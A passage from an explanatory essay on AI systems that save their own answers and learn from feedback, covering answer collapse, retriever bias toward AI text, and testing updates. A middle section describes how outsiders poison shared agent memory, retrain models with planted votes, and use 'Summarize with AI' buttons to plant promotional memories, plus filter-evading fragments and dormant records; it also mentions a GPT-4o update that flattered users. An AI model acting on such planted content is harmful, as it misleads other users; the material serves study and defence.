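Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above search results, cite AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even at the same search rank, according to *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026). None of these audits can show whether a cited page began as an answer from the same chatbot, so they don't measure how common write-back is on the web.

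### Simulating the loop

Druck and Smith simulated what would happen if generated answers were commonly retrieved as sources. They collected the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for 1,019 questions. In each round, a model wrote ten answers to a question from its current set of references. The model then expanded one or more of those answers into online articles, under instructions not to change the content, and the articles were added to the references for the next round.

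The simulations came in three designs:

- Replace All swaps every reference for a new article in each round, for ten rounds.
- Replace One swaps a single original page for an article in each round, for 20 rounds.
- Search removes nothing. It adds one article per round to a pool and retrieves the ten most relevant passages from the pool, for up to 30 rounds.

For comparison questions, a run had collapsed if all ten answers in a round named exactly the same items. For the others, a language model had to judge every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. With GPT-5.2 Chat, the shares of questions in a collapsed state were:

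| Design | Comparison questions, start | Comparison questions, end | Other questions, start | Other questions, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| Replace One | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Search | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |

Of all 1,528 simulations, which also included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. In a larger experiment with the Search design, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases rose from 22% at the start to 89% at the end. When the researchers added no generated articles, the answers kept varying as before.

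The answers converged on a partly arbitrary result. When GPT-5.2 was asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, its first answers each named a different selection. After five rounds, every answer named the same people. One streamer who had appeared in half of the first answers was now in every answer, while another who had appeared often was gone. Nine separate runs of this question ended with different lists, much as different songs became hits on the parallel music websites described earlier. Even items in all ten first answers dropped out about 7 to 10% of the time.

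### Does a model favour its own text?

Collapse often began after only one generated article was included in the references. By the second round of Replace One, 23% of comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 29% in Replace All, where every reference was already generated.

To find out why, Druck and Smith counted how often the model cited each kind of reference in that round. It cited 38.9% of the articles based on its own answers, 9.4% of the original pages that a detector classified as AI-generated, and 7.4% of the human-written ones. AI authorship in general therefore made little difference.

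Differences in measured quality do not fully explain why the model cited its own articles more often than the originals. GPT-5.2 scored all the references on eight aspects of quality and rated the model's own articles higher on most of them, especially for answering the question directly. But among references with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited 38.2% of its own articles and 13.3% of the originals. After adjusting for all eight scores, the citation rate was 26 percentage points higher for the model's own articles.

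This is good evidence that such articles have unusual influence, but it doesn't establish that the model favours its own writing. Each article gave a complete answer to the exact question, based on the same references that the model was reading again, so it would naturally agree with what the model was about to conclude. Druck and Smith say they can't separate this effect from a preference for style. Testing an article that a different model wrote using the same references would help to tell the two apart, but they haven't tried that yet.

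Other studies found weaker preferences or none. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), GPT favoured its own passages when rating them in general, but showed no significant preference when asked which passages were suitable for answering a question. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models cited papers from a catalogue to which generated papers were added each round. Of the real papers they saw, the models cited 33% at the start and 63% by round 11, while the rate for generated papers stayed between 27% and 34%. The real papers' share of all citations still fell, because they made up less of the catalogue each round.

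### What the simulations leave out

Druck and Smith's simulations add no new human writing. The Search design is the most realistic of the three, but its pool starts with a handful of pages and grows only through the model's own articles. On the real web, people would keep publishing reviews, complaints and new facts, which would compete with those articles for places in the search results. The simulations show that a closed loop usually narrows the answers, but they can't show how much new human writing would prevent this narrowing or whether it is already happening.

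Both researchers work for Graphite Growth, a marketing firm with a tool for tracking chatbot prompts, so the firm has a commercial interest in the subject. They published their raw data and left out several settings that made collapse faster, such as retrieving longer passages.

### When diversity falls and accuracy does not

The questions in *RAG Collapse* had no single right answer, so the study measured only diversity. Two other simulations measured accuracy as well.

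In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), of the South Korean search company NAVER, started with a pool of ten Google pages for each of 1,000 questions and added one generated article in each of 20 rounds. A small model wrote each article by combining some of the original pages, in the style of websites that try to rank highly in search. By the end, these articles made up 67% of the pool.

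| Share of generated articles in the pool | 0% | 50% | 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top ten, BM25 | 0% | 68% | 81% |
| Share of the top ten, language-model ranker | 0% | 76% | 80% |
| Correct answers, BM25 | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.7% |
| Correct answers, language-model ranker | 68.4% | 70.9% | 70.2% |

The generated articles rose further in the rankings than their numbers alone would explain, yet accuracy barely changed. One reason is that 67% of the articles were correct, compared with 52% of the original pages, so ranking them higher was partly justified. The articles were also generated only from the original pages. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding a lot of decent AI text to a search engine, but it doesn't test what happens when errors pass from one generated text to the next.

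In a second test, the model wrote articles without the original pages and deliberately changed names and numbers in them. Only 38% of the articles were correct. When they made up 67% of the pool, they took 19% of the top ten places in BM25's rankings and almost none in the language-model ranker's. With BM25, answer accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. The danger to accuracy thus depends heavily on how good the generated text is and whether the ranker keeps poor text out of the top results.

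An earlier simulation did include the full loop. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) had five language models answer 200 questions from each of four sets, added the answers to the document collection, and repeated the process for ten rounds. At first the new texts often helped. On one set, the share of questions with a correct document in BM25's top five rose from 62.5% to 82%. Later this share declined, and human-written text fell below 10% of the top 50 results. The drop in human-written text is less dramatic than it sounds because each question by then had about 50 generated texts, enough to fill all 50 places.

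Answer accuracy stayed about the same throughout, but individual questions settled into being answered either correctly or incorrectly, with fewer than 1% switching from one round to the next. By the tenth round, nearly all of the top five documents contained the right answer when the models answered correctly, and almost none did when they answered incorrectly. In earlier rounds, the top five for those incorrectly answered questions had often included correct documents.

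Average accuracy can stay the same while errors become harder to notice. Suppose the help-desk assistant answers a certain question correctly 70% of the time, and its answers then converge on one version picked at random. Everyone now has a 70% chance of getting the same right answer and a 30% chance of getting the same wrong one. Over many such questions, accuracy remains 70%. Before the change, however, two employees who compared notes would have found one right and one wrong answer 42% of the time, and might have called a technician. Afterwards their answers always match, so comparing them can't reveal a mistake.

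The effect of losing diversity depends on the question. If a password reset has one correct procedure, it is good for every answer to describe it. For a question about the best laptop, answers that converge hide reasonable alternatives even if nothing in them is false.

### Why retrievers may favour AI text

Retrieval can also favor generated text. Researchers have found that many embedding-based retrievers rank an AI-written passage above a human-written one with the same meaning, a tendency they call source bias. They test for it by having a model rewrite human passages, mixing the two versions and checking which ones the retriever ranks higher. Word-matching methods such as BM25 show no consistent preference, as *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes.

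One explanation is that retrievers favor text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model finds easy to predict. AI text tends to have low perplexity. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite documents at different levels of randomness and found that the more predictable versions got higher relevance scores. They then estimated the causal effect of perplexity for six retrievers on three datasets. Low perplexity significantly raised scores in 10 of the 18 combinations, though they describe the effect as relatively weak. Their method assumes that AI authorship affects scores only through perplexity, so it would attribute the effect of any other difference in style to perplexity.

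Two papers from 2026 attribute retrievers' preference for AI text to their training. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested four retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions with passages that people marked as relevant. The retrievers' preferences were mixed before this training, but afterwards they favoured AI text for the top result in seven of eight tests. In three of the eight, however, the preference for AI text had been stronger before training, which weakened or reversed it. Perplexity, measured with the retriever's own network, predicted which passage scored higher about as well as chance.

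*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. Only the five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels consistently favoured AI text, probably because they learned to use fluency and word choice as a shortcut for judging relevance. In MS MARCO, passages marked as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest and to use slightly more specific words, and AI text has the same features.

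The effect is often modest. On MS MARCO itself, AI text took 51 to 56% of the top five places, weighted by rank, with these five retrievers, compared with 50% for an even split. The largest share on any dataset was 67%. Huang and colleagues also reduced the bias in two ways, by balancing the surface features of relevant and irrelevant passages in training and by removing the part of each embedding that reflects those features.

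If training causes the bias, retraining a system on its own answers could make it worse. One retriever strongly favoured human text after Xion and Nejdl trained it on human-written passages, and favoured AI text after they trained it on AI versions of the same passages. A help desk that retrains its retriever on many saved answers might therefore make it rank those answers higher, adding to the effect of the ranking loops described earlier.

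### Three checks before saving an answer

On the open web, a search engine can try to filter out AI text or near-duplicates, but Druck and Smith have not tested whether such filtering prevents collapse. Detectors make mistakes, and they would miss an article that a person wrote based on a chatbot's answer. The operator of a private store has more control and can decide what to save.

Chinthala (2025), in *Bidirectional RAG*, proposes three checks. The first is grounding. A model trained to judge whether one text entails another compares each sentence s of the answer with each retrieved document x. The answer's score is

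grounding = average over s of (highest probability that any x entails s)

and it must reach 0.65. The second check, attribution, measures what share of the answer's citations point to documents that the system actually retrieved. The third, novelty, rejects an answer if its embedding has a similarity above 0.90 to anything already in the store.

Each check has a gap. Because the grounding score is an average, an answer with four sentences at 0.9 and one invented sentence at 0 scores 0.72 and passes. The attribution check confirms that a cited document was retrieved, but not that it supports the claim. The novelty check compares embeddings, so it has the weakness described earlier and can accept a loose paraphrase but reject a one-word correction.

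The most serious gap in the grounding check is that a stored mistake can support later answers that repeat it. Once the guess about compatibility mode is in the store, the search can retrieve it as a source. A second answer that repeats the guess then passes the check because the first answer entails it. An operator could prevent this by accepting only original articles as support.

Chinthala compared this system with ordinary RAG and with unfiltered write-back, which saves every answer. The tests used 500 questions from each of four sets, with three runs per set. These are the averages:

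| | No write-back | Unfiltered write-back | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 20.3% | 70.5% | 40.6% |
| Documents added | 0 | 500 | 140 |
| Citation score | 58.3% | 16.8% | 33.0% |
| Seconds per question | 31.9 | 54.1 | 71.0 |

The checks doubled coverage compared with ordinary RAG and added 72% fewer documents than unfiltered write-back. But coverage only measures whether the search found a document whose embedding was within a set distance of the question's. A saved answer is usually close to the question that prompted it, whether or not it is true, so the assistant's guess about the tablets would raise coverage as much as a tested procedure would.

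The citation score, which combines the precision and completeness of citations, was lowest for the system with the highest coverage. Even with the three checks, it was far below the score without write-back. On three of the four question sets, coverage without write-back was zero, so nearly all of the gain in coverage came from topics on which the store had held nothing close to the question. That makes it especially important to know whether the saved answers were right, but the paper reports no measure of answer accuracy. Its results do show that the checks limit how much a system saves.

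In *WRITEBACK-RAG*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured performance against known answers. For each practice question, their system checks whether retrieval improves the score and whether the resulting answer is good enough. If both conditions are met, it selects the documents that helped, and a language model condenses them into a short passage. On one set, 12,295 of 79,168 practice questions met both conditions. The system stores the passages in a separate index, so an operator can remove them without touching the original documents.

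Performance on new questions rose in all 48 combinations of method, model and question set, by an average of 2.14 percentage points. The system generated its passages once, from the original documents, so no generated text could serve as evidence for another. It needs many questions with known answers, which a help desk could get only from cases that technicians had confirmed. The conditions apply only to the evidence, not to the passage the model writes from it, so a mistake in the condensing step would still enter the index.

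## How outsiders can plant false feedback and memories

The failures described so far can all happen even when every user is honest. But when a system learns from everyone, anyone can change what it does for other people. At the help desk, a thumbs-up can change an article's ranking, a conversation can become a saved note, and a page the assistant reads can end up in its memory. The system needs these inputs to learn, so an operator can't simply shut them off.

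The damage depends on what an outsider can do and on whether users share a store:

| What the outsider can do | Each user has a separate store | All users share a store |
|---|---|---|
| Click or rate | Changes only the attacker's own results | Moves an article up or down for everyone |
| Converse | Changes only the attacker's own assistant, unless they get into someone else's account | Leaves a false note that the assistant retrieves for colleagues |
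| Publish a page or document | Affects each person whose assistant reads it | Can affect everyone after a single reading |

### False ratings

Clicks are easy to manipulate, as the Google engineer Pandu Nayak remarked, and so are ratings. Only honest feedback on the same items counteracts false votes, so a large total volume of feedback gives limited protection. Suppose article A has 30 thumbs-ups out of 50 ratings and article B has 40 out of 50. One person who adds 51 false thumbs-ups to A lifts it to 81 out of 101, just ahead of B. Ten thousand honest ratings of other articles would make no difference. Random errors in ratings tend to cancel out, as in the EvoRAG tests, but an attacker's votes don't, because they all shift the score in the same direction.

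Correcting for position bias can also help an attacker, because inverse propensity scoring gives extra weight to clicks on low-ranked articles, including false ones.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study led from MIT, simulated false votes on a language model that a company retrains on user feedback, so its result concerns a trained model, not a retriever. The attacker had an ordinary account and could only write requests and vote on the replies. The team mixed 200 replies rated by the attacker with 1,800 ordinary ones and retrained a small model on them. Before the attack, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal over the truth 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the attacker's requests, even though the test questions contained nothing from the attacker.

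The number of planted votes mattered more than their share of the total. With 100 planted votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary votes do little to cancel the planted ones because they aren't about the same claim.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 votes were planted, false claims appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions after 200 planted votes. This may be because the model could already produce the insecure pattern, so the votes only had to make it more likely. The team did not attack a commercial service, which might have other safeguards.

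### False cases in a shared memory

An attacker who can converse with an agent has more influence than one who can only vote, because the conversation can supply the content of a new record. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, tested such an attack on agents for medical records, online shopping and general-knowledge questions. They assumed that all users shared one memory and that the attacker could only send messages and read the replies. The attacker's aim was to make the agent mislead a different user later, for example by fetching the wrong patient's prescription.

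For each target, the attacker sent 10 or 15 questions, each in several versions, while other users asked 30 or 50 honest ones. The planted reasoning entered memory for 98.2% of the attacker's questions. The agent then followed it for 76.8% of other users' questions about the target. Averages ranged from 57% for patient records to 99% for one shopping agent.

These agents began with little or nothing in memory. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a medical agent, again assuming a shared memory, but with only two planted messages per attempt. When the memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When it already held six honest records, two of them about the same patient, the success rates fell to about 7% and zero. They rose to 38% and 27%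 when the attacker sent four messages and the agent retrieved ten records per question instead of three.

Six honest records are not a general defence, although an empty memory is clearly idealised. The re-examination used one pair of patients and far fewer planted messages than the original study. It also retrieved records by how closely their spelling matched the question, not by meaning. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of honest questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% for patient records but stayed above 80% for medications and shopping.

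Both studies suggest that planted and honest records compete for the few places in the model's input. If so, an attacker would struggle to take over a help desk's popular topics, which have many honest cases, but would find it much easier to target a rare printer error with no saved cases.

### How long planted content lasts

Some attackers never speak to the agent at all. In Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, the attacker controls one piece of content that the agent reads once during a task, such as an email or a document. The agent then carries on with ordinary tasks, so the content can affect them only through memory. The benchmark has 155 task sequences, some as long as 60 sessions, and covers five memory systems. These are the shares of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted:

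| Memory system | Plain content | Content refined for that system | After a long honest history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

For the runs in the last column, the agent had already stored about 48 honest conversations. Those runs also mixed tasks from several fields, which by itself lowers the rates. Low rates can still add up, and at least one later task went wrong in 45% of Memora's runs with a long history.

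The design of each memory explains some of the differences. Graphiti stored the planted text nearly every time, but its search returns short facts about how things are related, which can omit the planted instruction. Letta shows the model a core summary in every session. Planted content that reached this summary still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, whereas the effect faded over time in the other four systems. Planted content rarely reached the summary when Letta's memory was already full of genuine history.

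Agents also copied planted content into new notes. In A-MEM, when the refined content was planted, 63% of the tasks that retrieved any of it retrieved at least one copy saved after the original. As with write-back, one false entry can then look like several entries that agree.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

The best evidence from real use concerns advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts to plant promotional memories, from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries. The businesses had put the instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request that also told it to remember the business as a trusted source. Free tools for making such buttons were available.

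Each click could affect only the person who clicked. Microsoft, which sells software for detecting such links, did not measure how often the attempts worked. It says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier cases in its own Copilot. The report therefore shows that companies are trying this, but not how many recommendations they have changed.

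There is less evidence of other attacks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites security researchers' reports of similar weaknesses in Google's Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) mentions incidents in which people misled Meta's customer-support agents, but presents them as examples of manipulation by false information in general, not of planted memories.

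### Why filters miss harmless-looking entries

A filter that checks each record before the agent saves it can catch obviously false or dangerous ones. But it checks each record without the later request or the other records the agent will retrieve with it.

At the help desk, an attacker might plant one note that mentions a second company page for password resets, another that describes this page as faster, and a third that gives its address. Each note is plausible, but together they could send staff to a page the attacker controls. A single planted record can also have no effect until someone asks about one particular task.

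Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, measured these cases separately, using 1,227 test cases and ten models. The figures are the shares of responses that matched the attacker's aim:

| Planted content | No defence | Check before saving | Weighting by source | Combined defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false record | 45% | 5% | 44% | 4% |
| Fragments that look harmless alone | 52% | 23% | 17% | 12% |
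| A dormant record | 77% | 28% | 72% | 14% |

The combined version adds a filter for unusual records to the other two defences. Accuracy without an attack stayed at about 94% throughout.

Filters that look for hidden instructions have the same weakness. Dash and colleagues tested four of them on content that agents read as they work. The best one caught 84% of overt attempts but only 42.5% of attempts written like ordinary facts or past cases. It wrongly flagged 1% of honest content, while two of the others flagged about half. Retraining or adapting the filters for planted memories barely helped.

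Making a filter stricter can block honest users. When Dong and colleagues asked a model to flag anything potentially risky, it caught 123 of 135 planted messages to one medical agent but also flagged 34 of 50 honest ones.

### What the defences cost honest users

Giving each user a separate store stops one person's false notes from reaching another. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could still take over someone's account, though they did not test this. Separate stores also don't stop the promotional buttons, which write to the user's own memory. And people no longer benefit from one another's solved cases, so if 40 employees have the same printer fault, the assistant has to work out the fix 40 times.

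Limiting each account's influence works best for ratings. If each account gets one vote per article, the attacker who needed 51 false thumbs-ups for article A now needs 51 accounts. Those are hard to get at a company that issues one account per employee, but easy to get on a public website where anyone can open more. Dong and colleagues expect that several attackers working together could also get around limits on how many messages each account sends, but they did not test this either.

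Such limits also discard honest evidence. A technician who has used the same article to fix 30 laptops knows more about it than someone who has used it once, but both get one vote. Rarely used articles need a further rule, because they may have only two honest votes, which three false ones would outweigh. The help desk could wait for ratings from, say, ten different people before moving an article up or down, but an article that three people a year need would then take more than three years to move.

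Trust scores give less weight to sources with a poor record or none. In the *MemPoison* tests, weighting by source worked well against fragments, probably because losing one piece breaks the set, but it hardly affected single false records or dormant ones. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes how a source can behave well for a long time, earn a high score and then start planting false entries. Among honest users, trust scores mainly disadvantage newcomers, whose correct fixes count for little until they have built up a record.

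Scores that a model assigns by reading the content can be too strict or too lenient. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested such scores with two models. One rejected all 23 candidate records, which left the memory empty. The other accepted 82 records with full trust, and 54 of those were planted.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested how this kind of filter affects answers when nobody is attacking. A model judged whether each retrieved memory was trustworthy, without access to the question or the conversation the memory came from. It withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions, and in a review of 50 removals, the content justified only two. Accuracy did not detectably change, though the test could have missed a loss of two or three points. Bhowmik also tested a check that blocks anything not written by the user, but it was never triggered because the test conversations didn't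 record where text came from, so its effect on honest users remains unknown.

A delay before sharing gives the operator time to check an entry. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes keeping new memories apart until a separate control step promotes them to trusted memory. Promoted entries must follow a fixed structure and carry little authority, so the agent loses some of the flexibility of free-form notes. At the help desk, a new note could stay with the employee whose case produced it until a technician confirms the fix or the fix works for someone else.

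A waiting period alone is weak evidence that a record is safe, because a dormant record will cause no trouble during the delay. Waiting also holds back genuine fixes. If a network fault lasts two days and every note waits three, the fix reaches colleagues after the fault is over. The help desk could let technicians release urgent notes early and hold the rest. A planted note would be easier to remove while it was held, because no other answers would yet depend on it.

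## How to test an update before it takes effect

Holding an update back helps only if someone tests it in the meantime, using evidence other than the clicks or ratings that prompted it.

### From stored questions to live users

An offline test runs the old and new versions on the same stored questions, whose right answers someone has already confirmed. At the help desk, these could be past tickets that a technician closed. No user gets a worse answer during the test, and it can finish within hours. The test must use held-out questions, meaning ones that played no part in creating the update, because an update can easily improve the answers to the questions that inspired it. An offline test can't cover faults that nobody has reported yet or show how people react to an answer. A test on old clicks also favours rankings similar to the old one, as Chaney and colleagues warn.

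Interleaving compares two rankings on live users by merging them into one list. In a common version, each ranking contributes its highest article not already in the list, and a coin toss decides which ranking goes first in each round. Suppose the old ranking is A, B, C and the new one is B, D, A. In the first round, the old ranking goes first and contributes A, and the new one contributes B. In the second round, the new ranking goes first and contributes D, and the old one contributes C. If an employee clicks on D, the click counts for the new ranking.

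The coin tosses give both rankings equally good places on average, so position bias largely cancels out. Each employee also chooses between the two rankings for the same question, so differences between people matter less than they would if separate groups each saw one ranking. Joachims and colleagues used a merged list in their live test of corrected clicks. But interleaving measures only which articles attract clicks, so an article titled "Fix any printer in ten seconds" would win here too. It also needs a list of results, so it can't compare two written answers.

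An A/B test assigns employees at random to the old or new version and compares an outcome that the operator chooses, such as how often the same fault returns within a week. It works for any kind of update but needs many cases. If the old version solves 70% of problems and the new one 72%, the help desk needs about 8,000 questions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 2,000 questions a week, that takes eight weeks. A poorly chosen outcome can also hide a problem. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update measured whether people were pleased, so it missed the flattery. If both groups share one agent memory, mistakes that the new version saves will also reach the group using the old one, and the measured difference between the versions will be too small.

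A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a bad update but easily misses rare faults. If 5% of 2,000 weekly questions go to the new version, a fault that affects one question in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in the first week.

For agents that can change records, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) suggests running the new version in shadow mode, where it processes real requests but its actions have no effect. The paper also advises against letting a version change itself during a staged release, because the operator would then be watching an untested version.

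### Why a higher score is weak evidence

Suppose an update goes through an offline test on 200 questions. It repairs 14 answers and breaks 10, so the score rises by 2 percentage points. The other 176 answers don't help us choose between the versions. If the update were useless, each of the 24 changed answers would be as likely to be a repair as a breakage, like the toss of a coin. The chance of at least 14 repairs would be

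p = Σ C(24, k) / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.27, summing over k from 14 to 24

where C(24, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of 24. This calculation is a one-sided sign test. It shows that a useless update would do at least this well more than a quarter of the time.

To pass at the usual 5% significance level, the update would need 17 repairs and 7 breakages, a gain of 5 points. The help desk would need about 1,850 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points, if the rates of repair and breakage stay the same. Joachims and colleagues' corrected ranker had 95 wins and 60 losses, which gives a p-value of about 0.003.

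A system that keeps learning also proposes many updates. If the help desk tests 50 useless ones independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Testing each update at the 0.1% level would reduce the overall chance of a false positive to about 5%, but an update that changed 24 answers would then have to fix at least 20 and break no more than 4 to pass. Reusing the same 200 questions is also a problem, because the operator will gradually select updates that happen to suit those questions.

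### Gains within the noise

The sign test assumes that an unchanged system gives the same answers each time, but systems built on language models often don't. In *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for four methods of improving an agent's memory system: EvolveMem, AutoResearchClaw, MemPro and GEPA. Each method repeatedly tests the current version on a set of questions, uses a language model to revise the settings, prompts or code, and keeps the revision if the score rises.

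The team evaluated the version that each loop had selected three more times, unchanged. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, about 3% of outcomes flipped between two evaluations in loops that scored answers by word overlap. In loops that used a language model as a judge, about 10% flipped. Depending on the loop, between 50% (7 of 14 for EvolveMem) and 96% (22 of 23 for MemPro) of the accepted revisions had changed the score by less than two standard deviations of this random variation. Some of those gains may be real, but evaluating each version once isn't enough to distinguish them from chance.

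Most of the noise came from writing the answers, not from judging them. When the judge graded the same answers from MemPro's starting version twice, 0.4% of outcomes flipped. When the model wrote new answers from the same memory, 7.5% flipped. Rebuilding EvolveMem's memory with the same code flipped 17%. The choice of judge still mattered, though. A second judge, grading the same answers, turned one MemPro version's gain of 2.7 points into a loss of 0.15. (Judges can also share errors, so agreement between them proves less than it seems to.)

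Many failures were also not caused by the memory system. Fang and colleagues reran each question that MemPro's starting version had failed, then gave the model the correct evidence directly. Only failures that remained after the rerun but disappeared once the model had the evidence could be traced to how the system stored, retrieved or used its memories. These made up 34% of failures on LoCoMo, and 26% and 40% on two other benchmarks. On LoCoMo, another 31% disappeared on the rerun alone, and 34% stayed wrong even with the evidence. A help desk that rewrites an article after every wrong answer would similarly waste much of its effort, and could damage articles that were fine.

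### Repairs fade and breakages continue

Fang and colleagues also identified the stage of each system that caused the most memory failures. In EvolveMem and the original AutoResearchClaw loop, 17 of the 28 revisions aimed at that stage raised the score by more than the noise, compared with 1 of the 42 aimed elsewhere. But both groups of revisions broke about 4 to 6% of previously correct answers. A change to a search setting or a prompt affects every question, including those the system already answered correctly. For 427 of 499 broken answers, the revision had changed the retrieved text.

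The balance between repairs and breakages got worse as runs went on. The team compared the first and second halves of each run for six versions of the loops on three benchmarks, giving 18 cases. The share of questions that a revision repaired fell in every case, and in 16 of them, revisions in the second half broke at least as many answers as they repaired. On LoCoMo, the original AutoResearchClaw loop repaired 8.7% of questions per revision in the first half and 1.2% in the second, while the share it broke rose from 1.8% to 2.3%. Early revisions had fixed the largest fault, which left fewer failures for later ones to repair.

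Many of MemPro's late repairs were noise. The team evaluated the old and new versions three times each. Of the 98 late repairs it checked, only four were cases that the old version got wrong all three times and the new version got right all three times.

### Counting only the changes that last

The team then added three steps to MemPro. First, it evaluates every version twice and shows the agent which failures recur. Second, if a revision breaks answers, MemPro gives the repaired and broken questions to a separate session, which tries to narrow the change. Third, MemPro keeps a revision only if its lasting repairs outnumber its lasting breakages, a rule called paired acceptance. A repair is lasting if the old version failed the question both times and the new version answered it correctly both times, and a lasting breakage is the reverse.

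The update with 14 repairs and 10 breakages showed a gain in the first test. If only 5 of the repairs but 7 of the breakages recur when both versions are evaluated again, the update fails paired acceptance.

With the added steps, the narrowing session cut lasting breakages from 2.5 to 1.4 per revision. The table gives the percentage-point gains over the starting version on 1,386 held-out questions, with the standard deviation across runs. The two experiments used different models.

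| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified MemPro | 3.8 (2.0) | 3.2 (1.4) |
| Two evaluations, scores averaged | – | 2.6 (2.1) |
| All three added steps | 3.5 (0.3) | 4.8 (0.8) |

The full method gained about 3 to 5 points and the unmodified loop gained 3 to 4, but the difference was not statistically significant. The added steps did make the results vary less from run to run. Averaging two evaluations did not reduce this variation, so the reduction probably came from tracking individual questions or narrowing the changes.

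The experiment also shows why updates must be tested on held-out questions. Unmodified MemPro gained 16.2 points on the questions it used to choose revisions, about four times its gain on held-out questions. When the team doubled the number of questions used to choose revisions from 154 to 308 and evaluated versions repeatedly, the held-out gain rose to nearly 6 points. Using more questions to choose revisions may help as much as a better acceptance rule.

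### Trying to make a lesson fail

Two stricter acceptance rules appeared in November 2026. *When Should Agents Remember?* describes the first, which treats a new lesson as a hypothesis and tries to falsify it. The agent writes down when the lesson applies, what to do, what should happen as a result, and how to check that result automatically. It then tries out the lesson temporarily on 40 cases and saves it only if it meets three conditions:

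- On 8 cases where the lesson should help, the average score rises by at least 3 points.
- On 16 cases chosen to make the lesson fail, at most 5% do fail. Some of these cases only look similar to the original, and others lie at the edge of the lesson's stated scope.
- On 16 cases that the agent already solves, the average loss is at most 1 point.

If a lesson helps but applies too widely, the agent gets one chance to narrow it. For example, an agent learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request contained the word "reschedule". This raised the score by 10.4 points on cases where the lesson should help, but it failed 3 of the 16 hard cases because some users wanted a second event or a cancellation. The agent then limited the lesson to requests to change the time of a single matching event. The gain fell to 7.6 points, but the lesson passed all 16 hard cases.

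In one run, 104 of 380 proposed lessons passed. Another 101 were rejected even though they helped enough on the cases they were meant for. On average, they failed 22.8% of the hard cases. In a separate comparison, removing the hard cases from the test raised the share of saved lessons that did harm from 3.6% to 10.6% and lowered success on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, from 39.8% to 37.4%. When a language model's judgement replaced the automatic checks, 9.4% of saved lessons did harm.

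The paper proves that accepted lessons will, with high probability, also meet the three limits on other cases of the kinds tested. But the proof covers a version of the rule that uses confidence bounds to allow for chance, while the experiments used the raw rates. The difference is large with only 16 hard cases, because a lesson that passes all of them could still have a true failure rate of up to 17%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 5% would require the lesson to pass 59 cases without a failure.

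The method also needs tasks whose results can be checked automatically. The help desk can check VPN fixes against its network log, but it has no automatic check for advice on choosing a laptop.

### A guarantee that covers every update

Lonkar's rule, called evidence-governed adoption, deals with the problem of testing many updates. The operator freezes the proposed version before drawing fresh test cases. The new version must then do four things:

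- improve at least one main objective by a margin set in advance, compared with the current version
- stay within a set distance of a fixed reference version on every protected ability
- pass all mandatory checks, such as limits on which data it may read
- perform acceptably in a staged release.

Comparing every update with the same fixed reference prevents small losses from adding up. If each update were allowed to lose 1 point compared with the version before it, 20 updates could lose 20 points. With a fixed reference, the total loss stays within 1 point. Before replacing the reference, the operator needs to test the new one against the old one.

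An observed gain is not enough to pass. The rule uses a lower bound on the true gain:

lower bound = d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − w − √(8 ln(1/e) / m)

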